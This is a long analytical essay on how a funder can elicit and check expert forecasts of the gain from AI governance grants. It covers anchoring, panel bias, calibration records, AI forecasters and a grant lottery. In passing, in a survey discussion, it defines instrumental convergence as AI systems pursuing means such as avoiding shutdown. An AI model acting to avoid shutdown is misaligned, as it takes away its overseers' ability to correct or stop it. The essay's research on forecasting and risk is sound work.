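At least one participating superforecaster had misread the question, and titotal suspects many others did too. The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel's future votes, because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without an agreed judge. It also pointed out that the report's main findings had other support. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored.

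A funder's form could easily leave out possible answers or treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. If the options for a grant's effect start at "slightly more likely", an expert who expects the grant to have no effect or to do harm can't say so. If the form asks what share of a committee will support a bill, the answer is not an estimate of the bill's chance of passing.

### Remedies and their costs

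Asking for the gain directly seems the simplest remedy, since the expert then has no baseline to adjust from. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) reviews how medical researchers question clinicians. It notes that clinicians may find differences in probability easier to give than odds ratios, although odds ratios suit statistical models better. An odds ratio is the factor by which a treatment, or a grant, multiplies the odds of success. For a rise from 5% to 9%, it is about 1.9.

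The forecasters in DellaVigna and colleagues' pilot predicted effects directly, and a wider slider still raised their average answer by 75%. Asking for effects directly also allows inconsistent answers. For example, an expert can give a law a 90% chance of passing without the grant and then say the grant would add 20 percentage points, which implies a 110% chance with it.

Randomizing the order of the two questions takes little effort, but it doesn't restore the gain. In the table, the expert's real beliefs are 5% and 9%, and the second answer moves only a quarter of the way from the first answer to the expert's real belief.

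| Answers used | Without the grant | With the grant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real beliefs | 5% | 9% | 4 points |
| Baseline asked first | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| Funded probability asked first | 8% | 9% | 1 point |
| Average of the two orders | 6.5% | 7.5% | 1 point |
| First answers only | 5% | 9% | 4 points |

The method in the last row effectively gives the two questions to different experts, so nobody has an earlier answer to anchor on. It also removes the hint that the answers should differ.

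Putting the two questions to different experts requires a much larger panel. When one expert answers both, their general optimism or pessimism affects both answers and mostly cancels out in the subtraction, which doesn't happen with different experts. For equally precise results, the number of experts needed rises by a factor of 2 ÷ (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two answers that one expert would give. If r is 0.9, the funder needs 20 times as many people. At that correlation, if experts' answers have a standard deviation of 15 points and the funder wants a standard error of 2 points, it needs about 12 experts if each answers both questions and about 225 if each answers one. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for an average forecast in projects like theirs, but a comparison between two groups of that size would be too imprecise to detect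 most realistic funding gains.

A funder can't solve the problem by choosing experts who resist anchors. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that researchers can't reliably measure how susceptible a particular person is.

For small chances, experts can answer in frequencies, such as "20 in 1,000 without the grant and 23 in 1,000 with it", which makes a gain of 0.3 percentage points easy to write down. The form should fix the denominator, because answers with different denominators are easy to average wrongly. The average of "1 in 20" and "1 in 100" is 3%, but averaging the denominators gives 1 in 60, or 1.7%. The funder also can't safely compare frequencies with percentages from an earlier round or another panel. It isn't clear which format makes experts more accurate, and the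 Forecasting Research Institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its topics for future research (Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*).

With a panel of realistic size, a funder can measure how much asking for both forecasts side by side distorts the results overall. Suppose 24 experts assess 20 proposals. Each expert sees every proposal once, half of them with a grant and half without, and the funder randomizes which half. The estimated gain for one proposal then compares 12 experts with 12 others and has a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to be useful. Averaging over all 20 proposals reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points if the errors are independent. In a later session, the same experts give both forecasts for each proposal. If the average gain is 5 points in the first session and 2 in the second, anchoring has probably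 shrunk the side-by-side estimates by more than half. The funder could then scale those estimates up when comparing governance with other causes, but would still have to rely on them to rank the proposals.

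## Scepticism, optimism and the choice of experts

An expert who reports that a grant would add nothing may have stayed too close to the baseline figure, or may really believe this. Experts doubt several things about AI governance, and each doubt belongs in a different part of the formula. Campaigners and specialists often overestimate what a grant would add, so the average forecast depends heavily on which experts the funder asks.

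### What sceptics doubt

Some experts doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. Others accept the danger but think a particular policy would do little about it. Both doubts lower the policy's value if implemented, but don't change the probability of implementation with or without the extra funding. Doubts about politics affect those probabilities instead, and the effect depends on whether the expert thinks that governments won't act or that money won't influence them. The table applies each doubt to the invented reporting law, which has a 40% chance of being implemented without $1 million, a 60% chance with it, and a value of 1 unit if implemented.

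| What the expert doubts | What changes | Expected good from $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original figures | 0.20 units |
| That AI is so dangerous (the risk is a tenth as large) | Value falls to 0.1 units | 0.02 units |
| That the law would help much (it prevents half as much harm) | Value falls to 0.5 units | 0.10 units |
| That governments will act | Probabilities fall to 10% and 30% | 0.20 units |
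| That money moves governments | Funded probability falls to 42% | 0.02 units |
| That such numbers mean anything | No usable answer | Unknown |

Pessimism about governments doesn't necessarily change the grant's value, as the fourth row shows, but confidence in them can reduce it. An expert who thinks the law has a 90% chance of passing without the grant can't expect the grant to add more than 10 percentage points.

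Experts who think the exercise is meaningless may decline to take part, leave boxes blank, or write 0 to get to the next page. A funder who reads that 0 as an estimate records a view the expert doesn't hold.

An expert's doubts about one question can also distort their answers to others. Suppose an expert has good grounds for putting the risk at a tenth of the funder's figure, which would reduce the law's score to 0.02 units. If irritation with the subject leads the same expert to cut their estimates of the law's effectiveness and the grant's effect to a tenth as well, the score falls to 0.0002 units, a hundred times too low.

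### When a low answer is a bias

A low answer is biased only if it is lower than the evidence warrants. In Kang's model, the average net effect of energy lobbying was 0.05 percentage points, so an expert who expects almost no gain for a contested national bill has some evidence for that view. But 9.5% of state bills on private-sector AI succeeded in 2025, so an expert who gives such a bill a 1% chance should be able to name something wrong with it.

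The funder could test whether an expert's answers depend on relevant facts by describing an invented campaign twice, once with a good lawyer already on staff and once without. Each time, the funder would ask how much a grant for a lawyer would add. An expert who gives the same figure both times is probably expressing a general attitude to such grants.

Another check is to compare experts' forecasts of events that will soon be settled, such as whether a committee will vote next month. Whether AI threatens humanity has little bearing on such events. If experts who doubt the risk consistently give lower chances than equally well-informed colleagues, one group is probably letting its opinion of AI affect its view of politics. The outcomes will help show which group, though this takes many questions. If sceptics give each of 20 independent bills a 5% chance and are exactly right, three or more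 will still pass about 7.5% of the time. Three bills passing would therefore not be strong evidence that the sceptics are too pessimistic.

### Why experts disagree about the risk

Waiting for next month's votes cannot settle a dispute about extinction, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle one through argument. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned. A catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field, while all 11 concerned participants were experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

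The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of this movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Such small changes may be somewhat unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about joint projects with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

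The deeper differences between the two groups were about how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. Participants searched for events before 2030 that would change minds, and their best candidate for bringing the two sides together was a set of tests of whether AI can act autonomously. In expectation, it would close only about 5% of the gap.

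An expert's view of how well society will respond affects two terms of the formula at once. Someone who expects a good response will estimate a lower risk and a higher baseline probability of sensible laws, which leaves less room for a grant to help. That expert's low score for a grant may therefore come from faith in governments.

At the end of the debate, the two medians still differed by a factor of about 170. If both groups thought a treaty would remove the same share of the risk, their estimates of its value would differ by the same factor. But many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one argued that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance. The groups were also much closer on whether AI would cause severe harm within a thousand years, including large falls in population or very low well-being, giving this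 30% and 40% chances. A funder that cares about harms short of extinction should therefore ask about them separately.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers another explanation: many sceptics don't know the arguments. The 111 AI experts in the study tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

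The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing that term and believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Disbelief could also explain the unfamiliarity, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Each participant read one of four short texts, three warnings and an ordinary news article for comparison, and opinions hardly changed. Only 87 people continued past the readings, too few to detect a modest effect, but the result gives a funder little reason to expect that a briefing pack will change sceptics' minds.

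Experts can also agree with one statement about AI risk while doubting another. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise finds that people on opposing sides want to avoid catastrophe. It attributes their dispute over existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect, in particular about whether a system's behaviour follows from its design or emerges unplanned.

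Events seem to change people's minds more than arguments do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two sets of forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made nine months apart, rating AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. In its next survey, the Institute asked how likely it was that a single AI-driven event by 2050 would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. Superforecasters are therefore no longer reliably more sceptical than experts, at least about harms far smaller than extinction.

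### People who forecast their own success

A campaigner often knows more than anyone else about a bill's prospects, but wants it to pass and may need the funder's money. ControlAI, for instance, gave an estimate of its own chances in an appeal to donors. Research in other fields suggests how inaccurate such forecasts can be.

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, surveyed the leaders of 740 newly registered trials. On average, the leaders gave a 60% chance of a positive main result, a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients and a 72% chance of finishing on time. Among the trials with known outcomes, the success rates were 43%, 43% and 13%. On recruitment and timing, the leaders would have been more accurate if they had all answered 50%. They had some ability to tell which trials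 would get positive results, so an applicant's ranking of its own projects may be informative even if its probabilities are too high. Only 17% of the leaders replied, and they may not be typical, but a funder should still be particularly careful with applicants' forecasts of meeting deadlines.

Lawyers are a closer comparison, because they too have opponents. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) asked lawyers for the minimum result they would count as a win in a coming case, and their chance of achieving it. Across 481 cases, the average forecast was 64% and the success rate was 57%. The civil lawyers who gave chances above 75% forecast 81% on average and succeeded 63% of the time. But the least confident lawyers, who gave 45% or less, forecast 27% on average and succeeded 48% of the time. Cutting every advocate's forecast by a fixed percentage would therefore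 make the low ones less accurate. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were just as overconfident as those with less.

A campaigner's general optimism about a law mostly cancels in the subtraction, but overrating the campaign's own contribution inflates the estimated gain. *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community* (Lyons, McKay and Reifler) reanalysed interviews with 776 US lobbyists about 77 policy proposals. When their side had lost, lobbyists still claimed in 32% of answers that the client had achieved most or all of its objectives. Some of those claims may be fair, since a client can lose the vote and still win concessions. But the lobbyists a funder might think best qualified to advise it, those with high incomes, experience in Congress or homes in Washington, were more likely than others to overrate their success.

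Lobbyists for public interest groups tended to underrate themselves. According to the University of Exeter's *Higher earning “elite” political lobbyists overstate their own achievements, study shows*, they were 11% less likely to say they had achieved most or all of their goals, after accounting for actual outcomes. Many AI governance campaigners resemble this group, so a funder shouldn't assume that they all exaggerate. However, the lobbyists were assessing finished work and, unlike grant applicants, had no money depending on their answers.

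### Specialists and their own field

Experts without a grant at stake can still be too optimistic about their subject. Van Wesep (2016), in *The Quality of Expertise*, argues that people who choose to study a question believe the work will be fruitful, so even if people's beliefs about this are right on average, those who become experts will be the more optimistic ones. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this argument to AI researchers' predictions of rapid progress. The same argument would apply equally to diplomats who have spent their careers on arms control treaties.

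Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* examines large Delphi surveys about future technology, held in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. People who rated themselves top experts on a technology were more optimistic about it than those with less specialised knowledge, especially if they worked in business. Tichy attributes this to their personal involvement and says they underestimated how hard it is to put an invention into practice and get people to use it. Similarly, a specialist in inspection treaties might concentrate on sensors and give too little thought to whether a treaty will be ratified.

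However, specialists can judge individual projects harshly. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with blinded grant reviews, in which reviewers whose own work was closer to the applicant's gave harsher evaluations. Both findings could be true if experts overrate their field but notice the flaws in each proposal. In that case, a funder can trust a treaty specialist more to compare two treaty campaigns than to compare a treaty with a domestic law.

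### Panels close to the funder or the applicant

Reviewers' scores can depend on who chose the reviewers. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* covers 38,250 reviews of grant applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Reviewers nominated by the applicants gave an average score of 5.12, while those chosen by the foundation gave 4.43, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. The simplest explanation is that applicants name people who will like their work. But these are raw averages, so part of the gap may exist because applicants who nominated reviewers had better proposals.

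AI safety funders often pay the people they know best. Open Philanthropy funded the debate between sceptics and the concerned, and its staff helped choose the concerned group. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from the fellowship that funded the survey. The effective altruism movement has put a lot of money into AI safety, and 42% of the experts in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament had attended its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave about 2%.

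None of this proves that money or friendship changed anyone's answer, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to join such groups and to win grants from them. Either way, the effect on the average answer is much the same, and a funder will hear its own opinions repeated and may mistake them for independent support.

Critics have made this complaint about Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts ran. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports concern that AI Impacts had taken money from supporters of effective altruism and that the survey's questions reflected those supporters' fears. Grace replied that her colleagues held more varied views than people assumed, and that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction.

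### Refusals, zeros and who is left

The same survey shows how sceptics can drop out. About 20,000 researchers received invitations and roughly 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who expect doom. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face didn't take part because she rarely answers strangers who email her with extra work, a reason that people of any opinion might have. But refusals like Dietterich's remove sceptics in particular.

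A small panel's estimate is very sensitive to the choice of experts. Suppose ten experts estimate the gain from a grant, and six report no gain while four report 5 percentage points. The table shows how the panel's estimate would differ if the funder changed the panel slightly, or learned that some of the zeros were refusals to answer.

| Panel | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Six report 0 and four report 5 | 0 points | 2 points |
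| Two of the six give up their seats to people who report 5 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Three of the six were refusing to answer, and the funder leaves them out | 5 points | 2.9 points |

The original panel's median forecast implies that the grant is worthless, while its mean forecast implies that spending $1 million on a law worth 1 unit does 0.02 units of good. Replacing two panel members raises the median from zero to the highest answer anyone gave, but raises the mean by only one percentage point.

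Leaving out the refusals can also bias the mean, because people who refuse probably expect smaller gains than those who answer. If the three who refused would each have given between 0 and 5 points, the mean for all ten would be between 2 and 3.5. The funder could report that range and check whether the grant would still be worth making at the low end. The form could prevent much of the confusion by offering separate boxes for "I expect no effect" and "I can't put a number on this", with space to explain.

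### Choosing and questioning a panel

Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with people of other backgrounds and degrees of expertise. This keeps one group's bias from dominating, but the panel's average still depends on how many seats each group gets. The truth also need not lie halfway between the enthusiasts' and the sceptics' estimates. A funder should decide the mix before seeing any answers and report each group's results separately.

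Asking for each term separately stops a single doubt from affecting the whole score unnoticed. It also lets a legislative aide who thinks AI is harmless forecast a committee vote. But if different people answer for different terms, the funder can no longer run the whole formula on one person's beliefs. This matters when the terms are linked, as they were for the treaty under rapid AI progress. The funder can reduce the problem by asking for every term under the same set of scenarios, such as slow and rapid progress.

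Recording forecasters' reasons is useful, but asking for them doesn't necessarily improve the forecasts. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 212 of the lawyers to say why they might fail before giving a probability. Their forecasts averaged 64.3%, the same as those of the other 269, though 18 of the 212 declined to give any reasons. Another form of structure may improve forecasts more. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy, and found that structured reasoning improved their accuracy.

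Reasons also help the funder interpret a number. The LEAP surveys are designed to find out what people believe and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected a restriction to come later argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action. If they are right, a law requiring such restraint is less likely to pass. It would also change less if it did pass, and a funder could not tell this from a low probability alone.

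Experts should also disclose any money they receive from the funder, any ties to applicants, and any policy they have publicly championed. Disclosure lets the funder compare the answers of people with and without ties, as the Swiss records do, although it doesn't correct a forecast. Excluding everyone with a tie would be a mistake, because one funder is so large in this field that few knowledgeable people would remain. The funder could instead bar people from scoring their own group or its rivals, but still ask them for facts.

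Animal Ask's *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, written to guide research on animal welfare campaigns, suggests expert judgement and panels of superforecasters as two promising ways to estimate a policy's prospects. The two can be combined. Specialists could write down who chairs the committee, what the bill lacks and who opposes it, and forecasters with good records and no stake in the result could turn those notes into probabilities. The specialists would then correct factual mistakes but not set the final figure.

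Subject specialists are probably worth including, especially for questions about cause and effect. In Grewenig and colleagues' study, 127 professional economists predicted the experiment's effects far more accurately than the households did, and structured reasoning closed only part of the gap. The households were ordinary members of the public, so the study doesn't show that economists would have beaten proven forecasters. Discussion is unlikely to bring specialists and forecasters into agreement, since eight weeks of debate about extinction barely moved either side. If the two groups still differ about a grant, the funder can calculate its value from each group's forecasts and examine further only the grants whose ranking depends on which group is right.

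## How forecasts of this kind have compared with outcomes

When specialists and forecasters disagree about a grant, a funder can check how accurate earlier forecasts by similar people were. Energy research is a good place to start because experts in that field have often predicted what a programme would achieve with and without public money, or at several budgets.

### Energy research with and without public money

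Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, for reports measuring how effective the Department of Energy's applied research was. The Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) describes a method very close to the formula for grants. Six expert panels each reviewed one programme and drew two decision trees, which are diagrams of the possible outcomes and their probabilities, one with the Department's support and one without. They then multiplied each outcome's benefit by its probability, added up the results for each tree, and took the difference between the two totals as the programme's value.

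The National Research Council uses invented figures for efficient lighting to show how to value a government programme by the difference it makes. In the example, government money raises American industry's chance of a moderate advance from 30% to 50%, and its chance of a large one from zero to 10%. The expected benefit is $3,136 million with the programme and $2,323 million without it, so the programme is worth $813 million. Crediting it with the whole $3,136 million would overstate its value almost fourfold.

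The panels' estimates varied widely. Completing the research on hybrid cars would cost $567 million and bring economic benefits of $5.9 billion to $7.2 billion, or more than $27 billion if oil and gas prices were high. A programme on small-scale power generation would cost $205 million, but its estimated economic benefits never exceeded $83 million. According to the National Research Council, the Department had calculated benefits by assuming it would meet its technical goals, but several panels thought it very unlikely to do so on schedule. Late or partial success could still bring large benefits.

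These estimates compare a whole programme with no programme, so they don't measure the effect of extra funding. The National Research Council warned against using the ratio of benefits to costs to allocate extra money. It recommended redrawing the decision tree for a different budget and taking the difference between the two results.

Later surveys did ask about several budgets. Laura Díaz Anadón, Erin Baker, Valentina Bosetti and their colleagues ran them at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and FEEM, an Italian research institute. Experts predicted what technologies such as solar panels and nuclear plants would cost after low, medium or high public spending on research. The surveys defined these levels differently, and a "medium" budget could be from one and a half to about 16 times the "low" one.

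*The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* combines three surveys and expresses the effect of money as an elasticity, the percentage change in expected cost when the budget rises by 1%. An elasticity that is the same at every budget implies diminishing returns. For example, if raising a budget from $1 billion to $2 billion cuts the expected cost by 8%, the next $1 billion cuts it by only about another 4% of the original cost. An analyst who fits this kind of curve will therefore find diminishing returns even if the experts' answers don't show them. A safer method is to compare the gain per dollar between the low and medium budgets with the gain per dollar between the medium and high ones.

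The estimated effect of money can also depend on the survey. In the nuclear surveys, it rose by 25% when the analysts accounted for differences between experts, technologies and survey designs. Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues found in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (2015) that experts expected larger research budgets to lower the cost of solar power, but were less certain about costs under those budgets. The experts thought extra money would improve the best outcomes they could imagine more than the worst ones. A governance grant may work the same way, helping a lot if a bill gets a hearing and hardly at all if the legislature's leaders block it.

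### Costs fell faster than the experts expected

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019 (*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*). Some forecasts came from experts and others from simple models that extend past trends, assuming that costs fall steadily over time or as people install more of a technology.

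The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies. Both approaches also gave ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true cost. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, the models' ranges were much more likely to contain it than the experts' ranges. But both approaches underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies, together with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector.

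The results for the six technologies aren't independent, because the same policies and market conditions affected several of them. Díaz Anadón, who co-wrote the study, stressed in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that it covered one period and a set of correlated technologies.

A funder also can't tell from the 2019 costs whether these experts underestimated the effect of public research money, because only one budget was ever spent. They may have predicted too small a fall in costs at every budget and still have been right about the difference between budgets. If subsidies and growing demand caused most of the unexpected fall, research money may even have mattered less than they thought.

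### What funders predicted about their own grants

Open Philanthropy asked its staff to make predictions when they recommended grants. Prieto counted 2,850 of these predictions in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022). Staff had marked 743 of them as true or false by March 2022. Typical predictions were that a group would hire analysts within three months, or that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

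On average, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.217. This is the average squared error, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Statisticians can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty of the outcomes − resolution + calibration error

0.217 ≈ 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

Calibration error is small if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Prieto reports the 0.217 and the 0.037, and the other figures follow from the fact that about half of the predictions came true. A resolution of 0.037 is about what you would get if the predictions were split into two equal groups, with 70% coming true in one and 32% in the other. Staff therefore had a fair idea of how often things go well but a limited ability to predict which ones would.

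Prieto suggests that the low resolution reflects a lack of effort, since staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes. A funder choosing between grants needs resolution more than calibration. If an expert gives every law a 10% chance and 10% of them pass, the expert is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help the funder choose.

The clearest calibration error was in the most confident predictions. Of the eight made with more than 90% confidence, only slightly more than half came true. If that means five, and each prediction really had a 95% chance, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Staff made these predictions in the same document in which they argued for the grant, which may have made them more confident.

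Staff also scored their own predictions, and 487 were overdue for scoring. Prieto warns that staff may have chosen easy events to predict or given themselves the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases. If they put off recording failures more often than successes, the published record overstates their accuracy.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) found a similar pattern in 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that staff thought unlikely happened slightly more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. GiveWell also found that its staff and the groups it funds were often too optimistic about timelines, so a funder should be particularly careful with a forecast that a law will pass by the end of 2028.

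At Open Philanthropy, the lowest forecasts averaged 6%, while 12% of those events happened. The records don't show how a similar correction to an expert's small probabilities for the inspection treaty should affect the estimated gain from funding. If the expert gives 2% without the grant and 4% with it, doubling both figures raises the gain from 2 percentage points to 4, while adding 6 points to both leaves it at 2.

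### Too little AI progress, but not necessarily too few laws

Forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

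| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd's own forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters' forecast of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
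| AI researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most forecasters, so the typical forecaster's error was larger than Todd's. One reason Todd gives for the misses is that progress had sped up in 2024 and many forecasts assumed it would partly slow down again. Another is that people misread test scores, which tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

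Forecasts were more accurate over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several tests in 2025 were close. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and nearly 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks. These misses were again underestimates, but a funder who took Todd's examples as typical would exaggerate the usual size of the error.

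Forecasters who underestimate AI progress won't necessarily underestimate how much AI legislation will pass. Faster progress could cause accidents or public alarm and make legislators act sooner. It could also leave them less time to act and give AI companies more money for lobbying. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, even though they underestimated the technology. Institutions can change slowly while AI improves quickly. US states enacted fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, even though AI progressed very rapidly during that period.

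The Metaculus workshop's 2023 policy forecasts are too few to show how accurate such forecasts are. The five discussed earlier ranged from 7% to 16% and together implied 0.6 expected successes. If they were all exactly right and independent, there would be a 48% chance of at least one success by the deadlines. The revoked rule on reporting large training runs had a 15% forecast. The squared error of that forecast is 0.72 if the rule counts as implemented and 0.02 if it doesn't, so how accurate it looks depends largely on how the test is worded.

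Forecasting records on other subjects may not help much either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, but the forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some of the most consequential areas.

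Scoring forecasts about legislation before the deadline can also make experts look too sceptical, because a question is settled as soon as its bill passes but otherwise usually stays open until the deadline. Suppose experts correctly give each of 100 bills a 20% chance of passing within two years. After one year, ten bills may have passed, and the other 90 questions will still be open, except for any bills that can no longer pass. Someone who scores only the settled questions could see that all ten bills passed and conclude that 20% was far too low.

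*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had already happened with their deadlines still to come. Including them raised the apparent frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The effect would be much larger for a new set of questions about laws, because most of the deadlines would still be in the future. A funder can avoid it by scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed.

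### AI forecasters now match skilled people

Funders may soon get most of their forecasts from AI systems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its standard test (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but had argued a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

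Metaculus also compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the team of the best ten, so a funder would gain more from choosing a few good systems than from averaging many.

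Most questions in these contests are about whether an event will happen, which is the easier half of the funder's problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters at conditional questions. AI systems have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, that year. In September, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one.

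Even an accurate conditional forecast mixes the effect of a grant with the funder's reasons for making it. Alexander describes a possible solution that would be impractical for people but that an AI system could carry out. The system would forecast the bill's chances with and without the grant for every combination of background facts, such as whether the bill has a powerful sponsor or a rival donor is interested. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations. The method works only if the list includes everything important that affects both the funder's choice and the bill's prospects. Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

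The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure what the change caused. This should show whether a forecasting system treats correlation as causation. But a system that predicts effects accurately in a game may still be poor at predicting how hiring another lawyer would affect a bill.

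### The same record can hide a large gain or none

None of these records tests forecasts of the gain from extra funding, because none shows what would have happened under different funding. Prieto's and GiveWell's records cover grants that the funders made, Meng and colleagues compared forecasts with costs under the budgets that governments spent, and questions in the AI contests are resolved by what happens.

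Suppose experts give each of 100 funded laws a 60% chance of passing, and 60 pass, so the forecasts look accurate. If the laws would have had a 40% chance without the grants, the money added 20 successes, but if they would have had a 59% chance, it added only one. The record is the same in both cases, and more years of such records wouldn't help the funder tell them apart.

### A lottery near the cut-off

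A funder could test the gain directly by awarding some of its grants by lottery. The draw would give experts a real version of the coin toss that the accident-reporting question asked them to imagine. It could work like this:

1. Staff assess applications as usual, fund the clearly strong ones and reject the clearly weak ones.
2. For each application near the cut-off, experts forecast the chance of success with and without the grant.
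3. The funder draws lots to decide which of these applicants get grants.
4. After the deadline, someone who doesn't know who won the draw checks whether each proposal passed its test.
5. The funder compares the difference in success rates between winners and losers with the average gain that experts predicted.

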